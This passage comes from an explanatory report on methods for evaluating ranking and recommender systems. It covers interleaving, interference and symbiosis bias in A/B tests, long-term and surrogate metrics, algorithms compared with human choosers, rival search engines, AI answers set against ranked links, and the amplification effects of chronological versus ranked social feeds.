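Interleaving merges two rankings into one list and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the item. It needs far fewer users than an A/B test because each person's clicks compare the two rankings directly.

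In the team-draft version, the rankings take turns adding items to the list, like captains picking teams. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first in each round, and each adds its highest item that is not already on the list. Suppose someone searches for "bleed a radiator". Ranking A goes first in the first round and adds the guide, then B adds the video. B goes first in the second round and adds the diagram. The next item in A is the video, but it is already on the list, so A adds the forum.

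| Position | Ranking A | Ranking B | Merged list | Click credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guide | Video | Guide | A |
| 2 | Video | Diagram | Video | B |
| 3 | Forum | Guide | Diagram | B |
| 4 | Shop | Forum | Forum | A |

If the searcher clicks only on the diagram, B wins this search. People click more on items near the top, so the coin tosses are needed to give each ranking the better position about equally often over many searches. If B won 540 of 1,000 searches that had a winner, that would be about 2.5 standard deviations above an even split, which is fairly good evidence that people prefer B.

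The blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) describes an early comparison of interleaving and A/B testing by Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims. They tested rankings on a search engine for scientific papers and found that interleaving made it much easier to detect which ranking people preferred. Their main explanation is that choosing between two rankings is easier when they are side by side. Interleaving also removes much of the variation between people, since someone who clicks on everything gives credit to both rankings. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012), by Chapelle and colleagues, extended the evidence to two major commercial search engines.

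Later reports from shopping and travel sites measured interleaving's advantage over A/B testing. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* found interleaving 60 times as sensitive in ten experiments. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports a speed-up of about 50 times. At that rate, interleaving would need about 120,000 users for a comparison that takes six million in an A/B test.

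Airbnb also compared 29 interleaving tests with A/B tests of the same changes, and the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because A/B results are noisy too. But Airbnb also found a systematic problem when it used interleaving to test a ranker designed for an objective other than bookings. When the new ranker's listings appeared beside the old ranker's, people chose the old ranker's because they looked more attractive in direct comparison. Interleaving can therefore mislead when a ranking's value depends on the list as a whole. It is also poorly suited to testing whether a ranking brings people back next month, because every user has seen both rankings.

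### When one group affects the other

An A/B test assumes that the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone in the other group. Suppose a travel site has 100 rooms and will fill them all however it ranks them. It gives half its users a new ranker that helps them find good rooms faster. They book 55 rooms, and the other half book the remaining 45. The test shows a 22% gain, but launching the new ranker for everyone would add no bookings, because the first group's extra bookings were for rooms the other group would otherwise have booked.

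Creators can cause the opposite error. If a new ranker gives small channels more exposure, some of them may post more videos, and users in both groups will see them, so comparing the groups would miss this benefit. If only 1% of users have the new ranker, most creators won't notice any change in their audience, so the test can't measure how they would react to a full launch. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, give the same warning about Google's advertisers and publishers.

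One remedy is to randomise items as well as users. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) proposes a design in which all users can find every item and see the same version of it, but some users see the changed items ranked higher and others see the unchanged ones ranked higher. The design assumes that users have little effect on each other.

Another remedy is to assign each whole group, such as a city or country, to a single version, but this reduces statistical power. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) emphasises that the size of effect a test can detect depends on how many units the operator assigned, not just on the number of rows of data. A hundred million users in 50 countries may provide little more information than 50 independent observations.

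### Recommenders that share data

Most operators retrain their recommenders during a test, and often both versions are trained on the same logged data. Each version's performance then depends partly on data the other produced, which can make the two look more alike than they are. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

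Suppose the old recommender uses some places to show new videos and find out which are good, while a proposed replacement shows only videos already known to be popular. During the test, the replacement can also recommend the good new videos found by the old recommender, without using any of its own places to find them. If the operator then launches the replacement for everyone, the system no longer finds good new videos this way.

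A simplified version of Brennan and colleagues' model shows how this could lead to the wrong decision. If both versions learn equally well from any data, and users' data are fully shared, the true effect of a launch is

$$\text{true effect} = (\beta_{\text{new}} - \beta_{\text{old}}) + (\gamma_{\text{new}} - \gamma_{\text{old}})$$

Here β is how well a version does with a given set of data, and γ is how much the data it generates add to performance. Suppose the new version gets one more click per user from the same data, but its own data add one click per user and the old version's add three. A test with a shared log would show a gain of one click per user, because both groups have the same data. Launching the new version would lose one click per user, since its data would replace the old version's and 1 + (1 − 3) = −1.

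Brennan and colleagues examined three ways to reduce the bias:

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Each version trains only on data from its own users | Less training data, which may harm one version more |
| User-corpus co-diverted | The operator also divides the items, and users see only their group's share | Less training data and fewer items to recommend |
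| Cluster-randomised | Users with similar interests all get the same version | Less precise results, and clusters still overlap |

The three designs were tested in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, using recommenders that ranged from choosing at random to choosing what each user would enjoy most. In the worst cases, ordinary A/B tests overstated how often users accepted a recommender's suggestions nearly tenfold. All three designs reduced this bias. In the main comparison, dividing both users and items worked best and clustering worked least well, though clustering didn't introduce a new bias in the opposite direction.

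They also found signs of symbiosis bias in a real test on a large recommender. The new version boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. In countries without the boost, people also watched more of the recently published content if their viewing overlapped more with that of boosted countries. The obvious explanation is that the recommender had learned from the boosted countries which new items were good. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

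### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

A test can also change the system it is testing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told people to get some rest, but only for a random group of users.

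Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some of these people too little celebrity content, so it had little chance to learn that they liked it. The campaign provided evidence that they did, and the recommender then showed them more.

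The platform ran the campaign to get people to go to bed, but it unintentionally worked like the exploration in a bandit algorithm, because the recommender used people's responses to predict what they would watch. Random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase. This explanation for the increase is less certain, because it rests on patterns in what people saw and did afterwards. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed the lasting effect.

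### Google's advertising experiments

Users' behavior can also change during a test. Showing more advertisements on a search page may raise revenue immediately, but people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore them. If extra advertisements raise revenue by 10%, and over the next few months people become 15% less likely to click on any advertisement, revenue ends up at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of its original level, a loss of 6.5%.

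Hohnhold and colleagues needed to separate this slow change in users from the immediate effect of the extra advertisements. In one design, they gave two groups different versions for several months and then gave both the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. In the other design, they gave the new version to a fresh sample of ordinary users each day, for that day only. They compared these users with people who had used the new version all along to follow the change as it happened.

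In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. After each change, people's willingness to click on advertisements moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. They attribute these shifts to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

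Unlike the simulations of preference shifts, these designs measure how a system has changed real people's behaviour. They would be harder to use on a personalised feed, because even if both groups got the same ranker at the end, it would show them different lists based on their different viewing histories.

### How often short-term results reverse

Most of the specialists at the workshop thought effects rarely change direction over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But the size of an effect can change a good deal. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users typically takes about a month to reach half its final size.

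Sigerson and colleagues identify content quality as one area where reversals are more common. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, and the terms for clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements had the biggest effects. After a month, this group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active on most measures, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

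The Netflix figure is reassuring about the difference between two-week and two-month results, but it can't rule out a reversal like Facebook's, which appeared some time between one month and two years. Teams also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are bad, so the tests that run long are not a random sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence.

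An operator can look for slow effects by keeping a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version after everyone else gets a change. This denies those users any improvement and requires engineers to maintain the old version. Engineers may also keep revising the change during the test. The Netflix experiment that withheld two months of improvements from one group, for example, measured their combined effect and not the lasting effect of any one improvement.

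### Surrogate measures

Operators usually want to decide before the long-term results are in. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) explains that outcomes such as retention can take 30 to 90 days to measure, and that people normally join a test at different times. When operators decide, only the people who joined earliest have complete results.

A surrogate index predicts the long-term outcome from short-term measurements. Suppose that in past records, each extra day someone uses an app in the first week is associated with 20 extra days of use over six months. If a new ranker adds an average of 0.01 days per user in the first week, the index predicts a gain of 0.2 days per user over six months.

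*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this method. The short-term measurements must capture everything about the change that affects the long-term outcome, and the relationship between the two must be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Either assumption can fail. For example, an operator could send everyone a notification on the seventh day, which would raise use that week without making anyone like the app more. The workshop participants call this metric gaming.

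The old relationship may not be causal, either. People with plenty of free time use an app more both in the first week and in later months. If each extra day in the first week causes only five more days later, the true gain in the example is 0.05 days. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), a long experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, found that estimates from ordinary usage data could get the direction of an effect wrong. In the experiment, more advertising reduced listening and led more people to pay for the ad-free version.

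Fitting the index to earlier randomised experiments avoids most of this problem, but few operators have run enough long experiments. Chance can also make short-term and long-term effects look related. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will look better on both, even if both groups had the same version. An analyst can avoid this error by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves, then comparing short-term effects in one half with long-term effects in the other.

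Workshop participants often found it hard to beat a much simpler surrogate, the early value of the metric they cared about. They also distrusted complicated indices that nobody could explain to the people making the decision. They agreed that an operator can't check any surrogate without running some long experiments.

### Selection by repeated tests

An A/B test shows which version does better on the chosen metric, so the buggy version of Bing would have won a test that used revenue as the metric. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that finding a good metric is essentially the same problem as finding a good objective to optimise.

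The similarity matters when an operator keeps the winners of many tests. Suppose it launches 20 changes, each of which raises clicks by 1% and lowers users' satisfaction by 0.5%. Together they raise clicks by 22% and lower satisfaction by about 10%. If the operator measures satisfaction with a small survey, each 0.5% fall may be too small for any of the tests to detect. This can happen even if no engineer set out to make the system less satisfying and no version was trained to maximise clicks.

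The testing process is therefore a better candidate for having the goal than any one ranker. If the operator started choosing versions by return visits, the process would keep different versions, which is the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for. As in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, the process can also reward a version for changing its users, but only if the effects appear before the test ends.

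The time span over which the whole process optimizes therefore depends on the length of the tests and the choice of metric as well as the ranker. A reinforcement learner that optimizes for results months ahead may lose a two-week test to a ranker that predicts only the next click. Staff can override the result or choose a different metric, as Google did when it took long-term effects into account and showed fewer ads.

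## Comparisons with human choosers and rival search engines

An A/B test usually compares two versions of one system, so it doesn't show whether a friend, an editor or a rival company would have chosen better. Comparing a system with these alternatives fairly is harder, because the two seldom have the same information or task, and people often know which one made the choices.

### Predicting what a friend finds funny

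*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared recommender systems with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The researchers chose jokes because people should have many advantages at this task, such as knowing what a friend laughs at, while a typical recommender has only numbers.

Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in a column in Valley News (2016), three years before the paper appeared. In 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives, each person rated 12 jokes, then saw their partner's ratings of four and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight. The algorithm also made its predictions from four ratings, using patterns in how 454 people had rated the same jokes. For instance, if people who enjoyed a certain pun usually disliked a certain joke about lawyers, it would predict the same for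 anyone else who enjoyed the pun. The algorithm predicted more accurately than the partners did.

*It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes a Forbes article on the research, gives figures for 75 pairs of people, most of whom had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm picked the jokes people found funnier 61% of the time, compared with 57% for humans. If each prediction was a choice between two jokes, guessing would score 50%, so neither did very well.

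Unlike the friends, the algorithm had data on how hundreds of people had reacted to these particular jokes, and part of its success may have come from identifying the jokes most people like. A friend who could see each joke's average rating might have done as well. The task also suited the algorithm. A friend normally picks from all the jokes he knows and tells one at the right moment, but here he had to predict ratings for a list someone else had chosen.

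Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the recommender, partly because they thought they understood human recommendations better. A system can therefore predict a woman's taste better than her husband does and still have less influence on her choices.

*Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study by Narayanashetty and colleagues in which even complete strangers outperformed automated recommenders for users with atypical profiles. Algorithms that rely on similar users have little data to work with in these cases, because few other users resemble the person.

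### An editor and an algorithm on a news site

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports the most detailed comparison with a professional, an experiment on all visitors to a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. On each visit, the site randomly showed either the editor's homepage or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article. The algorithm picked from the roughly 80 articles the editor had already put on the homepage. It used a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News, which combined a reader's past clicks with what other readers were currently clicking on.

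The comparison came out differently for different readers and on different days:

| Comparison | Clicks on the algorithm's choice, relative to the editor's |
|---|---|
| Average over all visits | −1.1% |
| Same reader under both versions | About +4% |
| Readers with up to three earlier visits | Lower |
| Readers with 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days without fresh personal data | −11% |

The first two results differ in sign mainly because about a fifth of the people in the sample visited only once. The algorithm had no data on them, so it had to rely on what was popular, and the editor was better at judging that. The second comparison excludes one-time visitors because they never saw both versions, so the 4% gain applies to returning readers. The gain is also small in absolute terms. Readers clicked on the fourth article only about 27 times per 1,000 visits, and a 4% increase adds about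 one click to that.

The last result in the table comes from a programming error. For the first six days of January 2018, the algorithm could not load new personal data and used December's instead. Its recommendations got worse each day, though less so for readers with a long history on the site.

The editor also had an advantage when the news was surprising. Claussen and colleagues found that the algorithm did worse, relative to the editor, on days with unexpected turns in Germany's coalition talks or German gold medals in the Winter Olympics, and on days with unusual swings in demand more generally. An editor can see that a story matters before anyone has clicked on it. When the algorithm had little personal data, it matched the editor for readers with typical tastes but did worse for readers with unusual ones.

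Claussen and colleagues estimate that full automation would earn the site an extra $18,270 a month in advertising, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's salary and benefits. Their estimate looks optimistic because they apply the gain for returning readers to every visitor and the gain on one position to the whole page. A site could do better by using the editor's choice for newcomers and the algorithm's for regular readers. In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimate that the best combination of the two would raise clicks by up to 13%.

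The experiment is only partly a contest between human and machine, because the algorithm and the editor had different tasks. The algorithm could choose a different article for each reader, while the editor had to choose one for everybody, so some of the algorithm's advantage comes from personalisation that no editor could provide by hand. The algorithm also never had to find newsworthy stories among everything the journalists had written, because the editor had already done that.

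The algorithm was also optimized for clicks, whereas an editor may want readers to know about a dull but important vote. Claussen and colleagues reply that the site's editors watched the click figures closely and gave the most homepage space to the categories readers clicked on most. That makes clicks a reasonable measure of the editor's work at this site, which earned most of its money from advertising, but perhaps not at a public broadcaster.

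The researchers did rule out one other explanation, that readers click on personalised articles because they like being treated as individuals, whatever the article is about. In an online experiment with 1,413 Germans, they labelled a randomly chosen article "Recommended for you" or said that the editor had picked it. Neither label changed how often people clicked. The reluctance that Yeomans and colleagues found may therefore matter less when people decide quickly whether to click on a headline.

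### Language models as recommenders

A language model can recommend things roughly as a well-read stranger would. It has a lot of information about films and books, but no record of what similar users chose unless the operator supplies one.

This general knowledge alone has not been enough to predict individual preferences well. *LLMs as Better Recommenders with Natural Language Collaborative Signals* (2025) tested a plainly prompted language model on two datasets using AUC, the probability that a recommender ranks a randomly chosen item the user liked above one the user didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored 0.526 and 0.530. When the researchers calculated the score separately for each user and averaged the results, it fell to 0.477 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. The difference suggests that the model could predict, to a small degree, which items tend to get high ratings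 or which users tend to give them, but not what a particular person prefers.

*Do LLMs Understand Collaborative Signals?* (2025) also found that language models have limited ability to reason from patterns in what groups of users choose. Both papers describe attempts to improve the models by retrieving relevant records of other users' choices and adding them to the prompt. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. But even a much better model can't learn that people who bought a certain tent later bought a certain stove unless that information is in text it can access.

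### Google, Bing and the effect of a name

Search engines compete for the same queries, so comparing them should be easier than comparing an algorithm with a friend. The main difficulty is that people know the brands. A blind test removes the names and logos and asks people which results they prefer. A stronger version swaps the names on some pages, so that the experimenter can measure the effects of the results and the name separately. Suppose people rate result pages out of 10, with these invented averages:

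| | Labelled "Google" | Labelled "Bing" |
|---|---|---|
| Google's results | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Bing's results | 7.6 | 6.6 |

Swapping the labels shows that Google's results account for only 0.4 points of its 1.4-point lead (8.0 to 6.6), and its name accounts for the other 1.0. An ordinary survey would measure only the total lead.

Such a test still leaves out much of what people get from a search engine. It covers single queries, often ones the experimenter made up, and usually strips out maps, personalised results and the layout people are used to. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to use the rival engine in their everyday searches. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google, and installed a browser extension that recorded their queries and clicks.

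| Group | Treatment of Google users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Choose a default search engine, with help to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then a free choice | 58% switched, and 33% of those stayed with Bing |
| Default change | $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no later reminder | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was 46% after two months |

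Asking people to choose made hardly any difference, which suggests that most Google users thought they preferred Google. But about 19% of those offered the $10 bonus (58% × 33%) freely chose Bing after using it for two weeks. Two-thirds of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it, so habit can favour whichever engine someone has used most recently. Bing users hardly changed their minds after trying Google, presumably because they already knew Google.

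Continued use of a search engine does not necessarily mean that people prefer it. In the default-change group, 38% of the people still on Bing at the end said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

Allcott and colleagues also had the extension reverse Bing's ordinary results for some of the people they paid, so that the most relevant page came last. These people rated Bing's results and its overall quality significantly lower, yet Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a small increase to a fall of 9 points. Still, it suggests that an operator could make its ranking a good deal worse and lose few users, so market share is weak evidence of how well an engine ranks.

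In the researchers' model, removing inattention, the effort of switching and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, but Google would keep most of the market. They conclude that most people prefer Google, some strongly, but that its share is larger than its quality alone would give it. The participants were paid survey-takers on desktop computers, with more education and higher incomes than Americans in general, and switching search engines may be harder on a phone. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation, and Bing supplied data for the study.

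### The choice of queries

Which engine does better also depends on what people search for, so a comparison that used only recipe searches would not show which engines rank misinformation highly. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites an audit that ran conspiracy-related searches on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex and consistently found misinformation near the top of the results on Yandex and DuckDuckGo.

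Search results also change quickly. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated the same Google queries in October 2023 and March 2024, and found that on average only 35.7% of the pages returned in October appeared again in March. Google completed three major ranking updates and two spam updates during the study. The average quality of the websites in the results hardly changed, although it may have changed for particular kinds of query. A comparison of individual pages can therefore go out of date within months, even when an engine is no better or worse overall.

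Some of this turnover comes from website owners competing for position. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings* cites a study of more than 250,000 search results in which 58% of pages had definitely undergone search engine optimisation, or changes meant to make them rank higher. Much of this is legitimate, but spammers go further, for instance by building networks of sites that link to one another.

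AI answers have given spammers another target. *GEOHunter* (2026) studies a network that tries to influence what AI systems write in their answers. Traditional search spammers have to get a page ranked highly and then persuade someone to visit it. If an AI system reads the page and repeats its claims, the spammer no longer needs a person to visit. A fair comparison of AI answers and ranked links would therefore include some queries that spammers have targeted, such as requests for product recommendations.

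### AI answers and ranked links

Clicks are a poor way to compare an AI answer with a list of links, because people who read the answer may have no reason to click. Researchers use the term "good abandonment" for leaving a results page satisfied without clicking. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) evaluates a measure of success that predicts when this has happened. In 12 experiments on live users, the measure agreed in direction with sessions per user seven times and disagreed once, and the other four were inconclusive. In one test of a ranking model, clicks improved while predicted good abandonment fell, so an operator looking only at clicks would have missed a possible loss to users.

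*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18% of tracked users' Google searches produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above some results. These users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an AI Overview.

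We can't conclude from these figures that the summaries caused the difference, because Google chooses when to display them. It might show them more often for simple factual questions, which people can often answer from the results page anyway. But *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results and increased the number of searches that ended without a click. This matters a great deal to publishers, but we can't tell from it whether the searchers got correct answers.

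Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, a task with known answers. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a conventional search tool that used Bing's results or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI's information was correct, but they relied too much on the AI when it was wrong.

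The task favored the AI tool in that its users could ask a single question, while users of ordinary search had to look up four figures and do two divisions. But the researchers also put the tool at a disadvantage by always including the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last pair of cars, because they knew the AI model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. The experiment therefore shows what people do when an AI answer is wrong, but not how often they would get a wrong answer.

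Which tool is more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people who use links choose correctly 90% of the time, and people who use AI answers choose correctly 90% of the time when the answer is right and 40% when it is wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong, AI users choose correctly 87.5% of the time, which many would accept to save time. If 30% are wrong, they choose correctly only 75% of the time. The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, ran the experiments in spring 2023, before they could build on an AI tool that searched the web. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared. The finding about over-reliance will probably hold up longer than any estimate of accuracy from that period. In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful information in colour helped people notice errors and make better decisions.

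Another comparison favours AI answers more clearly, but its tasks also favour them. In *Search in Transition* (2026), university students worked on problems for English-language tests. Those who used only AI tools averaged 88% accuracy in 24 minutes, compared with 80% in 31 minutes for those who used only search engines and 90% in 35 minutes for those who used both. The problems included summarising and writing, which a language model can do itself, while a search engine can only find advice on how to do them. The result is useful to a student choosing a tool for such work, but it is weak evidence of which tool is better for finding facts.

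People could avoid many errors by checking an answer's sources, but how often they check depends on the setting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8% in a study where they talked through their thinking with a researcher, and 25.8% in an online experiment. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, people doing their ordinary searches very rarely clicked on the sources cited in AI Overviews. A laboratory study whose participants check sources carefully may therefore make AI answers look safer than they are in daily use.

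The form of the supporting evidence also affects how well people judge answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. They were given the whole document, the passages that a keyword formula called BM25 ranked as most relevant, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as those with the whole document, and faster. People with the explanations were also fast, but they trusted the explanations too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

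Most of these studies also give the two sides different information, so a worse result for the AI tool may mean only that it had worse material. An experiment by the Washington Post avoided this problem. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search page in October and early November 2024. About 29% of them saw an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the ordinary results, and the rest saw only the results. Both versions searched the same articles with the same retrieval system and carried the newspaper's name, so neither material nor brand could explain a difference between the groups.

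The paper concludes that AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased their consumption of shared information. Both effects concern what people read. What they learned from their own questions could not be scored because those questions had no answer key. The experiment also ran during the last weeks of a presidential election campaign, when many readers were probably searching for the same few stories.

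## Comparisons with chronological and reordered feeds

Many social media users can choose between a feed ranked by predicted reactions and a chronological one. Because both feeds come from the same platform, comparing them avoids the brand effects that complicate tests of rival search engines. Arguments about such comparisons are usually about amplification, the extra exposure an item gets under one ranking compared with a stated baseline.

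Suppose a post reaches 300 of 1,000 users under a platform's ranking. Its amplification depends on how many it would have reached under something else:

| Baseline | Users reached under the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 100 | +200% |
| Newest first | 200 | +50% |
| Most liked first | 400 | −25% |

Saying that a feed "amplifies" a post has no definite meaning without a baseline to compare it with. Most researchers choose the chronological feed because platforms used it before they had ranking algorithms and users understand it. But it isn't neutral, since an account that posts 20 times a day appears at the top 20 times as often as one that posts once.

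### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which had nearly two million accounts active each day, with a sample of 4% of the other users. They measured the amplification of a set of posts as

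$$A = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw at least one of the posts}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who saw at least one}} - 1$$

A user counted as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If 6% of the ranked group and 4% of the chronological group saw a party's posts on a given day, the party's amplification would be 50%.

The researchers applied this measure to posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. All the major parties had positive amplification, in some cases above 200%. These results don't show that the ranking favoured politics over other subjects, because the ranked feed also included posts from accounts people didn't follow. A ranked feed can also keep people scrolling for longer, which raises the reach of everything in it.

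In six of the seven countries, the largest party of the mainstream right had higher amplification than the largest party of the mainstream left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no significant difference in Germany.

Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification separately for each politician, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because a party's total reach counts each user only once. Suppose each party has two politicians, who each reach 10 different users under the chronological feed and 20 under the ranked feed, so every politician has an amplification of 100%. If the ranked feed shows the left's two politicians to the same 20 users but the right's to 40 different users, the left's combined reach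 stays at 20, an amplification of 0%, while the right's doubles from 20 to 40, an amplification of 100%.

Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country. For American news outlets, the results depended partly on who classified the outlets. With ratings from AllSides, partisan outlets got more amplification than centrist ones, and the right got slightly more than the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left had the lowest amplification, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed little.

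Ranking indirectly affected the control group, whose members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues therefore think their figures understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had influenced the system it was measuring. The researchers could not say why the right gained more, though they mention that parties use Twitter differently.

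### Divisive posts and what people say they want

A ranked feed might contain more angry posts than a chronological one because people like angry posts, even if they have no way to ask for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined this with 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Each person then answered questions about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

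The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological posts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary.

| Reader's judgement | Ranked relative to chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents after reading | −0.17 |
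| Wanting to see such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random ranked post was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.06 would mean that people preferred the ranked post about 52% of the time. For political posts, people preferred the chronological selection.

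Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten collected posts that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the ranked feed, but mainly because it dropped posts by the reader's political opponents and posts attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such attacks, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. Asking users what they want would therefore not be enough to make a feed less one-sided, at least with only about 20 posts to choose from.

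The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and reading 20 posts one at a time with a questionnaire is unlike scrolling. The ranking also influenced the chronological posts, because people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed. If the ranking had led someone to follow angry accounts, their chronological posts would be angrier too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's total effect.

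### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

An immediate reaction to a post may not last. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects during the 2020 American election. In a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they randomly moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for about three months.

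These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant effect on people's political knowledge, how far apart their views on issues were, or their hostility towards supporters of the opposing party (affective polarization). Some of these changes may have offset each other. For instance, more posts from moderate friends could soften someone's views, while more posts from untrustworthy sources could harden them.

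In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the ranked feed in this experiment was not Facebook's usual one. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, partly to reduce the visibility of unreliable news, and the original paper had not reported them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

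According to Courthouse News, an independent observer of the original project said that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Guess and colleagues responded in a letter published with the critique. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

A rough calculation suggests that the objection weakens the claim about the size of the difference more than the claim about its direction. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's was about 59. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, after 40 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% from then on,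 the usual ranking would have averaged about 68, still 32% below the chronological feed. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the 24% comes from comparing periods, not randomly chosen groups, so the estimate is only an indication.

The objection also applies to the findings on attitudes. People who kept the ranked feed had an unusually cautious version of it, so the experiment can't show how the ordinary version would have affected them.

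### Switching the algorithm on and off

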